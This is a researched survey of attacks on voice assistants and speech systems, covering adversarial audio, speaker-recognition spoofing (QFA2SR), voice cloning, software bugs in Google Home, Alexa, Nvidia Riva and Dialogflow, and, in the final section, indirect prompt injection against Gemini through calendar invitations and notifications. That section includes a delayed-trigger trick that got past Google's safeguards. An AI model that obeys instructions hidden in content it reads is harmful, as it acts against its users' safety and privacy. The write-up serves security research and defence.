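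Hardware offers less protection against adversarial audio than against ultrasound. *MetaGuardian* (2025) proposes protecting voice assistants with acoustic metamaterials, structures whose shape controls which sounds pass through them. These can block frequencies that speech does not need. But adversarial audio uses the same frequencies as speech, so a filter has to disrupt the attack without making the owner's speech harder to understand.

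Liveness checks and speaker recognition reject audio based on its source, without changing the recogniser. The PhantomSound attack got past liveness checks, and attackers can imitate an enrolled speaker. Other defences compare transcripts, but an audio-language model might not produce any.

Xu and colleagues recommend detecting anomalies and asking for a second form of authentication. The second measure works however the false command got in. For example, a lock that requires confirmation on the owner's phone stays shut whether the recogniser misheard a debate, received ultrasound or heard a burglar shouting. Confirmation will not help a company that transcribes thousands of strangers' calls a day, because there is no owner to ask. Such a company can have a second, unrelated recogniser check any transcript that would trigger a payment or another serious action. An attacker would then have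 to fool both with one recording, which Devil's Whisper and its successors suggest is difficult but possible.

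## QFA2SR and the imitation of an enrolled speaker

Adversarial audio can also make a voice product mistake one person for another. Phones use speaker recognition so that only the owner's voice wakes the assistant, and some banks use it to identify customers who call. In *QFA2SR*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fooled four commercial speaker recognition services and three voice assistants with recordings they made without sending the targets any trial queries.

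An attacker may not need such an elaborate method, because software can clone a voice from a short recording. Microsoft and Amazon have retired the speaker recognition services they sold to businesses, which leaves attackers with fewer targets but also makes it harder for outsiders to find out how safe the remaining products are.

### How a voice becomes a yes or no

A speaker recognition model turns a recording into a vector, typically a few hundred numbers, that depends much more on the speaker's voice than on the words. Two recordings of the same person should produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction. At enrolment, the system stores the vector from a sample of the owner's speech. Amazon Connect Voice ID, a service for call centres, needed 30 seconds of speech, according to AWS.

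When somebody speaks later, the system calculates a new vector and compares it with the stored one. A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The system accepts the speaker if the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers and Bob's stored vector was (0.6, 0.8). A stranger calls, and the recording gives (1, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60, and the bank rejects the stranger if its threshold is 0.70. But Bob's brother scores 0.72 and gets in, which is a false acceptance. If the bank raises the threshold to 0.78, it keeps the brother out but also rejects Bob on a day when he has a cold and scores only 0.71, which is a false rejection. Because Bob's score that day is lower than his brother's, no threshold can accept Bob and reject his brother.

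The stranger then alters the recording slightly, which moves its vector from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.28). This turns the vector by only 16 degrees but raises the score to 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80, which passes even the stricter threshold.

Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, measured how a stricter threshold affects both attacks and genuine speakers. They used English recordings to test a model trained on Chinese speech. At the threshold where the model accepted impostors and rejected genuine speakers at the same rate, 7.73%, the researchers' own attack succeeded in 60.24% of attempts. A much stricter threshold cut the attack's success to 0.06%, but the model then rejected 60.26% of genuine speakers. The language mismatch makes this an extreme case, though any bank that raises its threshold will turn away some real customers. With Voice ID, each business chose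 its own threshold between 0 and 100, as AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration* shows, so two banks with the same product could differ considerably in how easy they were to fool.

Some systems accept any speech, while others require a fixed phrase, such as "Hey Siri". A fixed phrase makes it harder to fool the system with an old recording of the owner, who probably said something else. Some systems check a voice against one claimed identity, and others search a group of enrolled people for a match.

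### Making the audio without trial queries

The attacker starts with a recording of another person speaking normally and looks for a faint alteration that raises the score for the target person. The optimisation is similar to EvilHarmony's, but the goal is a false identity instead of a false transcript. The alteration rarely changes the words, so a speech recogniser still transcribes the command.

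FakeBob, an earlier attack on speaker recognition, needed about 2,500 queries to its target. Chen and colleagues attacked a service from the Chinese retailer Jingdong that allowed 500 queries a day and charged 500 RMB per 1,000, so FakeBob would have taken five days and cost 1,250 RMB there. Voice assistants are even less convenient to query, because the attacker has to play every attempt aloud and learns only whether the assistant accepted it.

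QFA2SR does all this work on substitute models that the attacker controls. The attacker needs some recordings of the target person, perhaps from social media, but none of them has to contain the required phrase. An impostor can say "Hey Siri" in their own voice and alter the recording.

Chen and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial audio made using a substitute model fooled most other models less than 6% of the time, even when the substitute had the same design and training data as the target. They made three changes to improve this transfer rate.

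QFA2SR first changes the loss function to one that raises the target person's score and ignores everybody else's. This worked better than the formulas researchers commonly use to fool image recognition.

QFA2SR also attacks several substitute models at once, four of them in the commercial tests. The models' scores have different scales. A cosine score lies between −1 and 1, but another common scoring method is unbounded. If the attacker adds up the losses without rescaling them, the model with the largest numbers dominates, and the alteration fits that model at the expense of the others. QFA2SR rescales each loss using its average and spread during the search so far, which makes the models' influence more equal.

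Finally, the program randomly distorts the audio at every step of the search. It adds echoes and noise, changes the speed, cuts out short stretches and removes some frequencies. An alteration that works despite these distortions is more likely to transfer to other systems and to work when played through a loudspeaker in a room.

The random distortions helped most. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a standard attack succeeded in 18.9% of attempts. The better loss raised this to 27.2%, the additional models to 42.8%, and the distortions to 89.6%. In this test the attacker had the recordings the target person had used to enrol, which is unusual in practice. With other recordings of the same person, the attack with all three changes succeeded in 82.8% of attempts.

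### Sound files and loudspeakers

The table shows results for an attacker who has recordings of the target person, but not the ones used for enrolment. Chen and colleagues sent files directly to the commercial services, and played the audio to the assistants from 1.5 metres away in a meeting room with the air conditioner running.

| Target | What the attacker tried to do | Delivery | Success rate |
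|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Pass as a chosen person out of ten | File | 83% |
| iFlytek | Pass as a chosen person out of ten | File | 40% |
| TalentedSoft | Pass as a chosen person out of ten | File | 27% |
| Jingdong | Pass as the owner with a fixed phrase | File | 66% |
| Azure | Pass as the owner with a fixed phrase | File | 62% |
| TMall Genie, Alibaba's assistant | Pass as the owner with a fixed phrase | Loudspeaker | 70% |
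| Google Assistant | Pass as the owner with a fixed phrase | Loudspeaker | 60% |
| Siri | Pass as the owner with a fixed phrase | Loudspeaker | 46% |

The assistants were about as easy to fool as the services, even though the audio had to cross a room. The room may still have made a difference, because the assistants and services are different products with different thresholds. The assistant tests also used only six volunteers' voices, so one unusually easy or difficult voice could have shifted the percentages noticeably.

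Attackers succeed more often when they can try again. When Chen and colleagues allowed up to four attempts on Jingdong's service and selected the most promising recordings in advance, the success rate rose to 96%. Limiting users to one or two attempts would therefore help, though it would also annoy customers with a bad phone line. Attackers also succeed more often when they can imitate any enrolled speaker, and on Azure the success rate for this was 92%. A smart speaker that has a whole family's voices enrolled may give an attacker several people to imitate, if they all have permission to do what the attacker wants.

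The researchers stopped once an assistant accepted the false voice, so they did not show what an attacker could do next, but they said an attacker might read the owner's messages or delete reminders.

The paper calls the attack imperceptible, mostly in the sense that people don't mistake the speaker for the target. In the fixed-phrase tests, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 12 dB, so the alteration had roughly one fifteenth of the recording's power. Chen and colleagues compare it to background noise. When they asked 126 people whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker, only 20% matched QFA2SR's audio to the target person. Most people would therefore hear a stranger on a noisy line. An automated phone system has no person listening, but a bank clerk who expects an elderly woman might notice a young man's voice.

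### Why the usual defences cost so much

Cleaning the audio before verifying the speaker is a poor defence against QFA2SR. On one freely available model, a filter that smooths out sudden peaks raised the share of attack recordings rejected from 10.4% to 84.6%, but cut the share of genuine speakers recognised from 97.2% to 29.6%. With a gentler filter, the model still recognised 91.5% of genuine speakers, but the filter stopped almost none of the attacks. Cleaning lowers the scores of genuine and attack recordings alike, so it has much the same drawback as a higher threshold.

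Liveness checks did somewhat better against attack recordings played through a loudspeaker. The best of three detectors caught 80.2% of these, but it also rejected 20.9% of real people. It caught only 11% of the recordings submitted as files, because these contained no traces of a loudspeaker. A check of this kind might therefore suit a smart speaker whose owner could tolerate being refused about one time in five, but it offers little protection to an online service.

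### Seven vendors and two known decisions

Chen and colleagues reported the attack to all seven companies whose products they had tested. They emailed TalentedSoft and used the official reporting websites of Microsoft, iFlytek, Jingdong, Apple, Google and Alibaba. The reports included code, demonstrations, an explanation of the cause and suggested countermeasures.

All seven vendors thanked the researchers. iFlytek rated the flaw a moderate risk and paid 1,000 RMB. TalentedSoft said it would develop a plan to fix the flaw. The paper mentions no rating, payment or promised fix from Microsoft, Jingdong, Apple, Google or Alibaba.

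iFlytek's rating is hard to fault. Its service was less than half as easy to fool as Azure, and iFlytek can't know whether a customer uses it to label speakers in a meeting or to approve payments. For a bank, though, a 40% chance of accepting a stranger would be far more than a moderate risk. TalentedSoft made the only promise of a remedy, and even that was a promise to make a plan. It is not obvious what the plan could contain, since the defences that stopped the attack also shut out many genuine speakers.

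### A cloned voice is usually cheaper

A criminal who already has recordings of a bank customer can clone the customer's voice instead of making adversarial audio. Cloning software takes a sample of someone's speech and reads any given text aloud in a similar voice, so it can produce a fixed phrase that the customer was never recorded saying.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, a free voice-cloning toolkit succeeded against Azure in 10% of attempts and against Jingdong in 40%, while QFA2SR succeeded in over 60% on both. They attributed cloning's lower success rate to the poor quality of the cloned speech, which lost much of the speaker's natural rhythm. But the toolkit was based on research from 2018, and cloning has improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate its present danger. Cloned speech was more convincing to human listeners. In the same listening test, 39.3% of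 participants matched the cloned voices to the target, about twice as many as for QFA2SR.

In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox, writing for the magazine Vice, cloned his own voice with a commercial service from ElevenLabs and used it to call the automated line of Lloyds Bank in Britain. After some failed attempts, the clone passed the voice check, and Cox could get his balance and recent transactions. The line had also asked for his date of birth, which is often easy to find. Lloyds said that it knew about synthetic voices and was taking countermeasures, and that its voice check was still more secure than traditional security questions. That may well be true, since a thief can buy the answers to security questions in bulk but has to clone each voice separately, though it is less reassuring for customers with many recordings of their voice online.

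Checks for synthetic speech do not fully solve the problem either. Voice ID gave each caller a separate score for the risk that the voice was fake, according to AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk*. Azure left this check to its customers, because its service was not meant to distinguish a live person from an imitation or a recording, according to Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?*. Biometric Update's *Amazon Connect VoiceID* lists a report that Andre Kassis, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, got a deepfake past a popular system that checked both the speaker's identity and whether the voice was fake. Vendors of synthetic speech can also add an inaudible watermark that identifies it later, but Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *ScrambleMark* that they evaded detection on three commercial watermarking platforms, including Google's SynthID.

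### A voice rebuilt from scores

Hwang and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need a recording of the victim. Their attack works on systems that return a similarity score as well as a yes or no. The attacker submits 50 recordings of other people under the victim's name and notes each score. Each score indicates the angle between the victim's vector and the recording's vector, which the attacker can calculate. The 50 scores together give a rough estimate of the victim's vector, much as distances to known landmarks give a position on a map. A speech synthesiser trained for this purpose then produces a voice that matches the estimate.

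The attack succeeded in 62% to 92% of attempts on five publicly available models at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, and in 17% to 60% at a stricter threshold. A slower version, which adjusts the voice after each score, succeeded every time on all five models, even at the stricter threshold, and needed about 800 queries on average.

The synthesised voices were also hard to detect. A deepfake detector flagged only 12.55% of them, compared with 55.90% of the voices from an ordinary synthesiser. It also wrongly flagged 8.05% of real recordings, so it flagged the attack only slightly more often than genuine speech. The researchers suspect that the detector had learned the typical flaws of common synthesisers, and that their own training had altered those flaws. They tested only one detector, and a vendor could retrain it on such voices.

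The simplest remedy is to hide the score from callers, who do not need to see it. Businesses want it so that they can accept a weaker match for a balance enquiry than for a large transfer. A limit on failed attempts would also help, because 50 recordings of other people should produce a long series of rejections. Neither measure would stop an ordinary voice clone made from the victim's own speech.

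### How Microsoft and Amazon left the market

Microsoft restricted its speaker recognition service before ending it. According to its *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition*, only customers who worked directly with Microsoft's account teams could register, and they could use the service only for the purpose they had registered. Picovoice's *Microsoft Azure AI Speaker Recognition Alternatives*, a guide from a competitor, adds that Microsoft stopped accepting new registrations and then announced the retirement. Microsoft set the end date at 30 September 2025, and its notice gives no reason.

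Amazon closed Voice ID to new customers on 20 May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. AWS's *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025) says only that AWS made this decision "after careful consideration". It suggests that customers switch to Pindrop, a company that sells voice authentication and fraud detection, or send callers a one-time PIN by text message.

Neither company has said that cloned voices made its product untenable. CRN's *AWS Ending Support For These 10 Services* lists Voice ID alongside unrelated products, such as a tool for analysing video from security cameras, so it looks more like Amazon was dropping services that sold poorly. Simon Marchand, a fraud and biometrics consultant, was harsher, saying in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) that Amazon lacked the expertise and had invested too little. That is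 an outsider's opinion, though it fits Amazon's decision to recommend a specialist's voice product. If Amazon had considered voice biometrics unsafe in general, it would probably have recommended only the PIN.

Retiring a service protects its customers from attacks on that service, but a bank that moves to another vendor still has to decide how similar two voices must be to count as a match. Callers may also have to enrol again. AWS told its customers that this would be necessary because they could not transfer enrolments to Pindrop, but Biometric Update reported, in an article updated to clarify this point, that a transfer was possible. A one-time PIN protects against voice imitation because an attacker who copies a customer's voice would also need to read the customer's text messages.

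### What outsiders can still test

In 2023, Chen and colleagues could test Azure with speakers they had enrolled themselves, but three years later Hwang and colleagues could not. Hwang and colleagues write that by early 2025, Azure and Amazon had restricted academic testing of their services under their responsible AI rules. The researchers chose to respect these rules and instead asked two smaller vendors for permission, Picovoice in June 2025 and Phonexia in January 2026. They did not obtain approval from either, and they do not say whether the companies refused or never answered.

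They therefore tested freely available models, including some from Alibaba's researchers and one from Nvidia, and argued that commercial products probably have similar weaknesses because they use similar technology. This is plausible, but it leaves a large gap because the attack's success also depends on how a product is configured. In their own tests, changing the threshold alone reduced the success rate from 92% to 60% on one model and from 68% to 17% on another. Only the vendor and its customers know which threshold a bank uses, how many attempts it allows and whether it returns a score, so outsiders without access to a product can't tell where in that range it falls.

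Restrictions have some value because they deprive attackers of a cheap place to practise, and a vendor has good reason not to let anonymous customers build a database of other people's voices. But they hinder researchers more than they hinder criminals, who can call a bank without asking for approval. A researcher who did the same might face legal trouble, depending on the country and the bank's rules for testers.

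Vendors also lose out when their products go untested. QFA2SR gave seven companies a working attack on their own products, with code and demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues had nothing comparable to send to Picovoice or Phonexia, because they had shown only that other people's models were vulnerable. A security team can easily close such a report on the grounds that its product was never tested. Vendors could avoid this by giving approved researchers a test account with volunteers' voices and the same settings a bank would use. This would cost little and put no real customer at risk.

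## The Google Home account-linking flaw and other ordinary software bugs

An attacker can also take over a voice product through an ordinary software bug, without playing a sound or imitating anyone. In January 2021, the security researcher Matt Kunze told Google that a stranger within Wi-Fi range of a Google Home speaker could link their own account to it and then listen to the room from anywhere. Google first replied that this was intended behaviour, but later changed the linking process and paid Kunze $107,500, more than 20 times what it paid for the EvilHarmony report on altered audio.

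Researchers have also found ordinary software bugs in Alexa's web services, Nvidia's speech software and platforms for building voice agents, which are programs that talk to a company's customers. Vendors fixed most of them within months.

### What a linked account could do

A Google Home has no screen, so people manage it through a phone app and a linked Google account. Kunze (2022), in *Turning Google smart speakers into wiretaps for $100k*, explains that he looked into the linking process because a linked account had so much control over the speaker. Someone with a linked account could create routines, which are lists of commands, such as turning off the lights and reading out the weather, that the speaker carries out at a set time. They could do this from anywhere, so an attacker with a linked account could give the speaker commands over the internet.

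Kunze took ideas for harmful commands from *Light Commands*, including opening a garage door and guessing a smart lock's PIN. These depend on what other devices the household owns, but he wanted an attack that would work on any Google Home. Apps for the speaker didn't offer one, because they received only a transcript of what the user said to them. The speaker could also make phone calls, so he scheduled a routine that called his own number. A minute later he answered his phone and heard himself through the speaker's microphone.

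A victim would have had little chance of noticing the call. An attacker could silence the assistant's voice beforehand. The speaker's lights turned solid blue during the call, but Google's support page listed this colour as a request to verify the speaker and did not mention calls. The speaker also still answered most requests, though it could not play music.

A linked account also gave access to other devices in the home. Kunze loaded a test version of a smart-home app onto the speaker and used it to send web requests to his printer and router, both of which returned his Wi-Fi password in plain text. He could also read and change files on the speaker, but could not work out how much damage someone could do this way.

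### The missing check

To find out how linking worked, Kunze recorded the traffic between the phone app, the device and Google's servers. He started with a Chromecast, Google's device for playing video on a television, because it shares much of its design with the Google Home and has no voice recognition to set up.

To link a user's account, the app first asked the device, over the home network, for its name, a digital certificate and an identification number. It then sent these details to Google's server with a linking request. When Kunze sent the same request with his Google Home's details, the server linked his second account to the speaker.

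The server accepted the three details as proof of the right to control the speaker, but anyone on the same network could get them from the speaker. Google did not check whether the owner had agreed to the new account.

Google had protected other functions better. Since June 2019, the speaker had rejected most direct requests, such as a restart, unless they included a secret token. But anyone with a linked account could obtain the token, so an attacker only had to link an account first.

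Many researchers had examined these devices without noticing the flaw. In 2019, the hackers behind CastHack, who found thousands of Google's devices exposed to the internet, said an attacker could not reach a Google Home's microphone. Kunze thinks others had concentrated on the commands a device accepts directly, which mostly change basic settings. He requested only harmless-looking information from the speaker and carried out the harmful part of the attack through Google's servers.

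A guest on the home's Wi-Fi could have used the attack, and so could a malicious app on the victim's phone, even without special permissions. Kunze also found a way in without the Wi-Fi password. When a Google Home lost its connection, it opened an unprotected network so that its owner could enter new Wi-Fi settings. A nearby attacker could cause this by sending forged disconnection messages, which most home networks do not guard against. The attacker could then join the temporary network, collect the three details, let the speaker reconnect and control it from anywhere.

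Dan Petro of the security company Bishop Fox had used part of this trick in 2014, when he built a gadget that forced nearby Chromecasts into the same setup mode and played a pop video on them. Kunze traces the flaw in the Google Home to the design it shares with the Chromecast. A stranger who takes over a Chromecast can do little more than play unwanted videos, but a Google Home has a microphone and may control a lock. Google added scheduled routines in 2018 and apps that run on the speaker in 2020, and Kunze guesses that the engineers who built them assumed linking was already secure.

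### From "Intended Behavior" to $107,500

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 January 2021 | Kunze reports the flaw |
| 20 January 2021 | Google closes the report as "Intended Behavior" |
| 11 March 2021 | Kunze sends more details and a demonstration |
| 19 March 2021 | Google reopens the report |
| 20 April 2021 | Kunze receives a reward |
| 5 April 2022 | Google announces higher rewards for its Nest and Fitbit devices |
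| 4 May 2022 | Kunze receives a bonus |
| Late December 2022 | Kunze publishes his findings |

Google's initial decision to close the report is understandable. Its own app listed nearby speakers to any new user on the same network, so easy linking was at least partly deliberate. Kunze does not describe what he sent in January, and the analysts may have had too little information to see how far an attacker could get. He took seven weeks to send additional material because he was busy with school. It apparently changed the analysts' minds, because Google reopened the report eight days later. If Kunze had accepted the first answer, the flaw might have remained for much longer.

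Kunze knows of two changes. Google's server now links an account only if somebody has invited its owner to the "Home", the group in Google's app that contains the speaker, and routines can no longer start phone calls remotely. The first change adds the missing check, and the second limits the damage if an attacker links an account some other way. An attacker can still force the speaker off the Wi-Fi network and read the three details, but can no longer use them to control it. Google's devices with screens have further protection because their setup network requires a password, shown on the screen as a QR code.

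The timing of these changes is less clear. Android Central's *Google Home speaker vulnerability could've let hackers listen in on your conversations* says Google fixed the flaw by April 2021. Kunze gives no date for the fix, but he received his first reward that month, so Android Central may have inferred the date from the payment.

Kunze gives the total bounty as $107,500. The Hacker News (2022) and SecurityWeek's *Researcher Says Google Paid $100k Bug Bounty for Smart Speaker Vulnerabilities* report the same figure, though SecurityWeek attributes it to him. He does not say how much of it was the later bonus. He waited almost two years after his first report to publish, far longer than the usual 90 days, so owners had plenty of time to receive the fix before others could copy the attack.

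### One click on an Amazon link

The 2020 flaws in Alexa's web services came from two mistakes and let an attacker install skills and read a customer's voice history after a single click. Barda, Zaikin and Shriki, the Check Point researchers who found the flaws, explain how the two mistakes combined.

A browser normally stops a page on one website from reading private data on another, unless the second site permits it. Some Alexa services allowed this for all of Amazon's subdomains, the separate sites under Amazon's main address. This was safe only as long as no attacker could run code on any of them. But one subdomain answered invalid requests with an error message that could include code from the request, and the victim's browser ran that code as part of an Amazon page.

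A request to install a skill also had to contain a secret token, meant to prove that the request came from Amazon's own pages. Alexa's service sent this token along with the list of installed skills. An attacker's code could therefore fetch the list while the victim was logged in, take the token and install a skill without the victim's knowledge. The attack began with a link to a real Amazon address, so a customer who checked the link would have found nothing suspicious.

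The attacker could also replace a skill the customer used with another from the store. The account profile contained personal data such as the customer's home address. The voice history could include conversations with a bank's skill, although Amazon did not record bank login details.

Fixing the error message alone would have stopped this attack. But a similar mistake on any other subdomain would have made it possible again, so restricting the permission was more important. Barda and colleagues do not describe how Amazon fixed the problem. Oded Vanunu, Check Point's head of vulnerability research, said in a company press release that Amazon had "responded quickly".

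### Nvidia's open speech servers

Companies that do not want to send recordings to Google or Amazon can run speech software on servers they control. One such product is Nvidia's Riva, which handles speech recognition, translation and synthetic speech. *NVIDIA Riva Vulnerabilities Leave AI-Powered Speech and Translation Services at Risk*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports 54 internet addresses, at several cloud providers, where anyone could use a Riva server without logging in. A stranger could use expensive hardware at the owner's cost or overload the server, and might be able to steal a company's own models.

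The problem came largely from the standard installation, which accepted connections from any address, so without a firewall the server was open to the whole internet. Customers could follow Nvidia's instructions and install certificates, but these only encrypted the traffic and proved the server's identity to its users. The server still did not check who the users were. Riva passes its work to a second program, the Triton Inference Server, which runs the models. The installation exposed Triton too, so an attacker could bypass Riva even if the customer had secured Riva itself.

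Each of the two unprotected parts has its own CVE identifier:

| Identifier | Part without a login | CVSS score | Reported to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23242 | Triton Inference Server | 7.3 (high) | 15 November 2024 |
| CVE-2025-23243 | Riva's own interface | 6.5 (medium) | 5 November 2024 |

SecurityWeek reports that both flaws affect version 2.18 and earlier on Linux, and that version 2.19.0 fixes them. The Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for reporting flaws to vendors, published its two advisories on 13 March 2025, about four months after the flaws were reported. The advisories are *NVIDIA Riva Triton Inference Server Missing Authentication Vulnerability* (2025) and *NVIDIA Riva gRPC API Missing Authentication for Critical Function Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025).

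The Riva flaws were far easier to rate for severity than *Alexa Versus Alexa*. An attacker connects to Riva over a network, needs no account and does not have to trick anyone, so the CVSS questions have obvious answers. The Zero Day Initiative, the Spanish institute INCIBE and the UAE Cyber Security Council all rate the Triton flaw 7.3. The UAE's alert labels the 6.5 flaw "High", apparently by mistake.

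People could still disagree about whether Nvidia or its customers were at fault. Trend Micro expected some people to dispute that these were security flaws, and Alfredo Oliveira, one of the two researchers who found them, told SecurityWeek that Riva servers should not be exposed to the internet. Leaving a server open without a firewall is careless, but a customer who follows Nvidia's guide and installs the certificates has good reason to believe that the server is protected. Nvidia released an update instead of leaving the problem to its customers.

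That update protects only customers who install it, whereas Amazon could repair its web services for everyone at once. But an administrator can tell whether a system is vulnerable by looking up its version number, since INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23242* (2025) lists all versions before 2.19.0 as vulnerable. The entries for the Echo flaw gave owners no comparable way to check.

### Voice-agent platforms in 2026

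Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer-service chatbots and voice assistants, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). In *Rogue Agent* (2026), the security company Varonis describes how an attacker who could edit one of a company's bots might have taken over others.

Developers can add their own code to a Dialogflow bot, for example to check what a customer has entered. SecurityWeek reports that Google ran the code of all such bots in a project in one shared environment. Any bot's code could overwrite a file that the system used to run the code of all of them. An attacker who replaced this file could read conversations with all these bots and make them ask customers for their passwords. The attacker could then restore the original code of the bot used for the attack, so that the developer's console looked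 normal while the altered file kept running.

The attacker needed permission to edit a bot that already used custom code, so the most likely attacker was a dishonest employee or a criminal using a developer's stolen account. Varonis informed Google in November 2025, and Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed it in June (The Hacker News, 2026). Both companies said they had seen no sign of a real attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because the logs available to customers did not record the change to the file. Customers also could not inspect the shared environment, so they had to trust Google that the fix worked.

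Rogue Agent has no CVE identifier, but another Dialogflow CX flaw from the same year does. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2026) describes a missing permission check in the function that imports a bot's instructions. A user with certain limited rights might have used the flaw to take over a company's whole cloud project. It is listed as CVE-2026-4764, with a severity score of 9.4. According to the entry, the flaw was patched on 15 March 2026 and customers do not need to do anything. A search of the CVE catalogue for Dialogflow would find this flaw but miss Rogue Agent, so the catalogue is incomplete even for conventional bugs.

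Smaller products had simpler mistakes. Vexa, which transcribes meetings, gave any meeting's transcript to anyone who requested it by the meeting's number, without requiring a login. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25058* (2026) lists the version that fixes this. In Pipecat, a free toolkit for building voice agents, strangers could hang up other people's calls through a connection meant for testing phone calls. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54695* gives this flaw a severity score of 7.5 and lists version 1.4.0 as the fix.

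A second Pipecat flaw, which allowed attackers to run their own code on a server, received a severity score of 9.8, the same as the flaw that lets an Echo obey commands from its own speaker. But OSV's *CVE-2025-62373* (2026) notes that it affects only an optional, undocumented component that is off by default. The scores of conventional bugs can therefore also be a poor measure of the danger to a typical user.

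### Why vendors can fix these bugs

An analyst who repeats Kunze's steps with a spare account gets a clear result, because the server either links the account or refuses. With adversarial audio, the result may depend on the room, the volume and the current version of the recogniser, so an analyst who tried a recording from *Devil's Whisper* only a few times could easily conclude that the report was wrong.

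Google was also clearly the company that had to act, since it ran the server that accepted the link. A laser attack on a smart lock, by contrast, might involve three companies. Responsibility for the Riva flaws was less clear because customers had set up the exposed servers, but only Nvidia could change the software.

If a server does not check whether the owner has invited a new user, a programmer can add that check without changing how the speaker understands speech. But retraining a speech recogniser to resist a doctored song may make it worse at understanding ordinary customers.

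Google can test its repair by trying to link an uninvited account before every software release, and a single success would show that the flaw is back. For a retrained recogniser, a vendor can only estimate how often an attack succeeds. If an attack recording still works 3% of the time, a test that plays it 100 times would miss the flaw about once in 20 tests, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05.

Even a conventional test covers only the routes the tester thought to check. A customer who had secured Riva's own interface could have confirmed that it blocked unauthorized users without noticing that they could still get access through Triton.

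Some reports about voice agents describe no specific fault. Kriplani (2025), in *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency*, warned that criminals could easily use Retell AI's voice agents to make large numbers of convincing fraudulent calls. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that helps researchers and vendors handle reports of flaws, published the warning on 24 November 2025. It had notified Retell in August and four other voice-agent companies in September, but none of the five had sent a statement by the time of publication.

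The companies may have had other reasons for their silence, but the report was also hard to act on. It attributes the problem to "insufficient" guardrails, or filters on the language model's input and output, but doesn't define what would be sufficient. Kriplani advises developers to restrict what their agents can do and to have a person approve risky or large-scale tasks. These measures could prevent a good deal of fraud, but they don't give Retell a way to test whether the problem is fixed.

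## Gemini on Android and instructions hidden in phone notifications

*Gemini's Secret Affair*, published by the security company SafeBreach on 3 June 2026, describes an attack on Google's Gemini that starts with an ordinary text message. If the victim asks Gemini to read out their notifications, it can follow instructions in the message and open a connected window or start a video call. The attacker therefore doesn't need a loudspeaker, a laser or an imitation of the owner's voice.

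Google had already dealt with a similar attack through calendar invitations in 2025. Or Yair, a SafeBreach researcher who worked on both attacks, got past the new defences by making Gemini ask two questions at once, only one of which the victim heard or understood.

### Why a message can work as a command

Older assistants could read a message aloud with little risk of obeying it, because one program fetched the text, another turned it into speech, and neither looked for requests in it. Gemini instead uses a language model, which receives Google's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and the message as one long text, and predicts what should come next. This leaves it open to prompt injection, which researchers call indirect when the user unknowingly brings the attacker's text into the conversation.

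Telling the model where each piece of text came from helps only partly. In February 2026, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that language models often identify the source of a text by its style, according to a summary by the cloud security company Aviatrix. By inserting text that imitated a more trusted source, they got models to leak data in 61% of their tests.

Hidden instructions matter more if the model can act as well as talk. Gemini's main model plans how to meet a request and passes tasks to agents, specialised helpers for services such as Calendar, Gmail and Google Home. Each agent has its own tools, such as one that deletes a calendar event. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes two safeguards in this design. Only the main model can start an agent, and agents don't share their working material. But an agent has to return its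 results to the main model, and if those results are a list of calendar events, one of the titles can be the attacker's text.

### An invitation to open the window

Nassi and colleagues tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and the subject lines of emails, and say shared documents could also carry them. An attacker needs only the victim's email address. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. The researchers assumed that most people never change the default, and noted that the stricter settings do not keep out a jealous partner or a colleague, who is already a known sender.

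The user might notice a strange title, but would have to look for it. Witts (2025) reports in *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* that, in the version the researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference, the calendar hid the instructions behind a "show more" button.

The attack began when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent returned the titles, and the main model read the hidden instructions. Google's safeguards stopped these from starting an unrelated agent immediately, so the researchers added a delay, using a technique Johann Rehberger had published. The instructions told Gemini to wait until the user said something common, such as "thanks", before opening the window. By then Gemini was answering a new message, and the safeguards no longer stopped it.

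In an apartment in Tel Aviv, the researchers used this method to open the windows and switch on the boiler and lights. BGR's *Hackers Used An Infected Calendar Invite To Hack Gemini* reports that they believed this might be the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences. They also made an Android phone join a Zoom call and stream video of the user. Other invitations deleted a calendar event, made Google Assistant read abuse aloud, or sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

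The paper lists 14 such scenarios, though not all were new demonstrations. It relies on Rehberger's work for the scenario involving false information in Gemini's long-term memory. It also describes a worm that an attacker could build, which would steal email addresses and send itself to them.

All the tests used the researchers' own accounts, and the paper gives no success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks this and other attacks down into stages, notes that a question about the calendar is not guaranteed to activate the hidden instructions. The videos show that the attack was possible on a product in everyday use, but not how many invitations an attacker would have to send.

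### How the researchers rated the danger

Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk assessment from the car industry. They rated the impact of each attack by its worst effect on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. For the likelihood, they gave the attack 0 to 3 points on each of six questions, with more points for an easier attack, and took the average. By their definitions, a typical calendar attack scores 3 for equipment (a laptop), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for prior knowledge (an email address), 3 for preparation time and 2 for what the user has to do:

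(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

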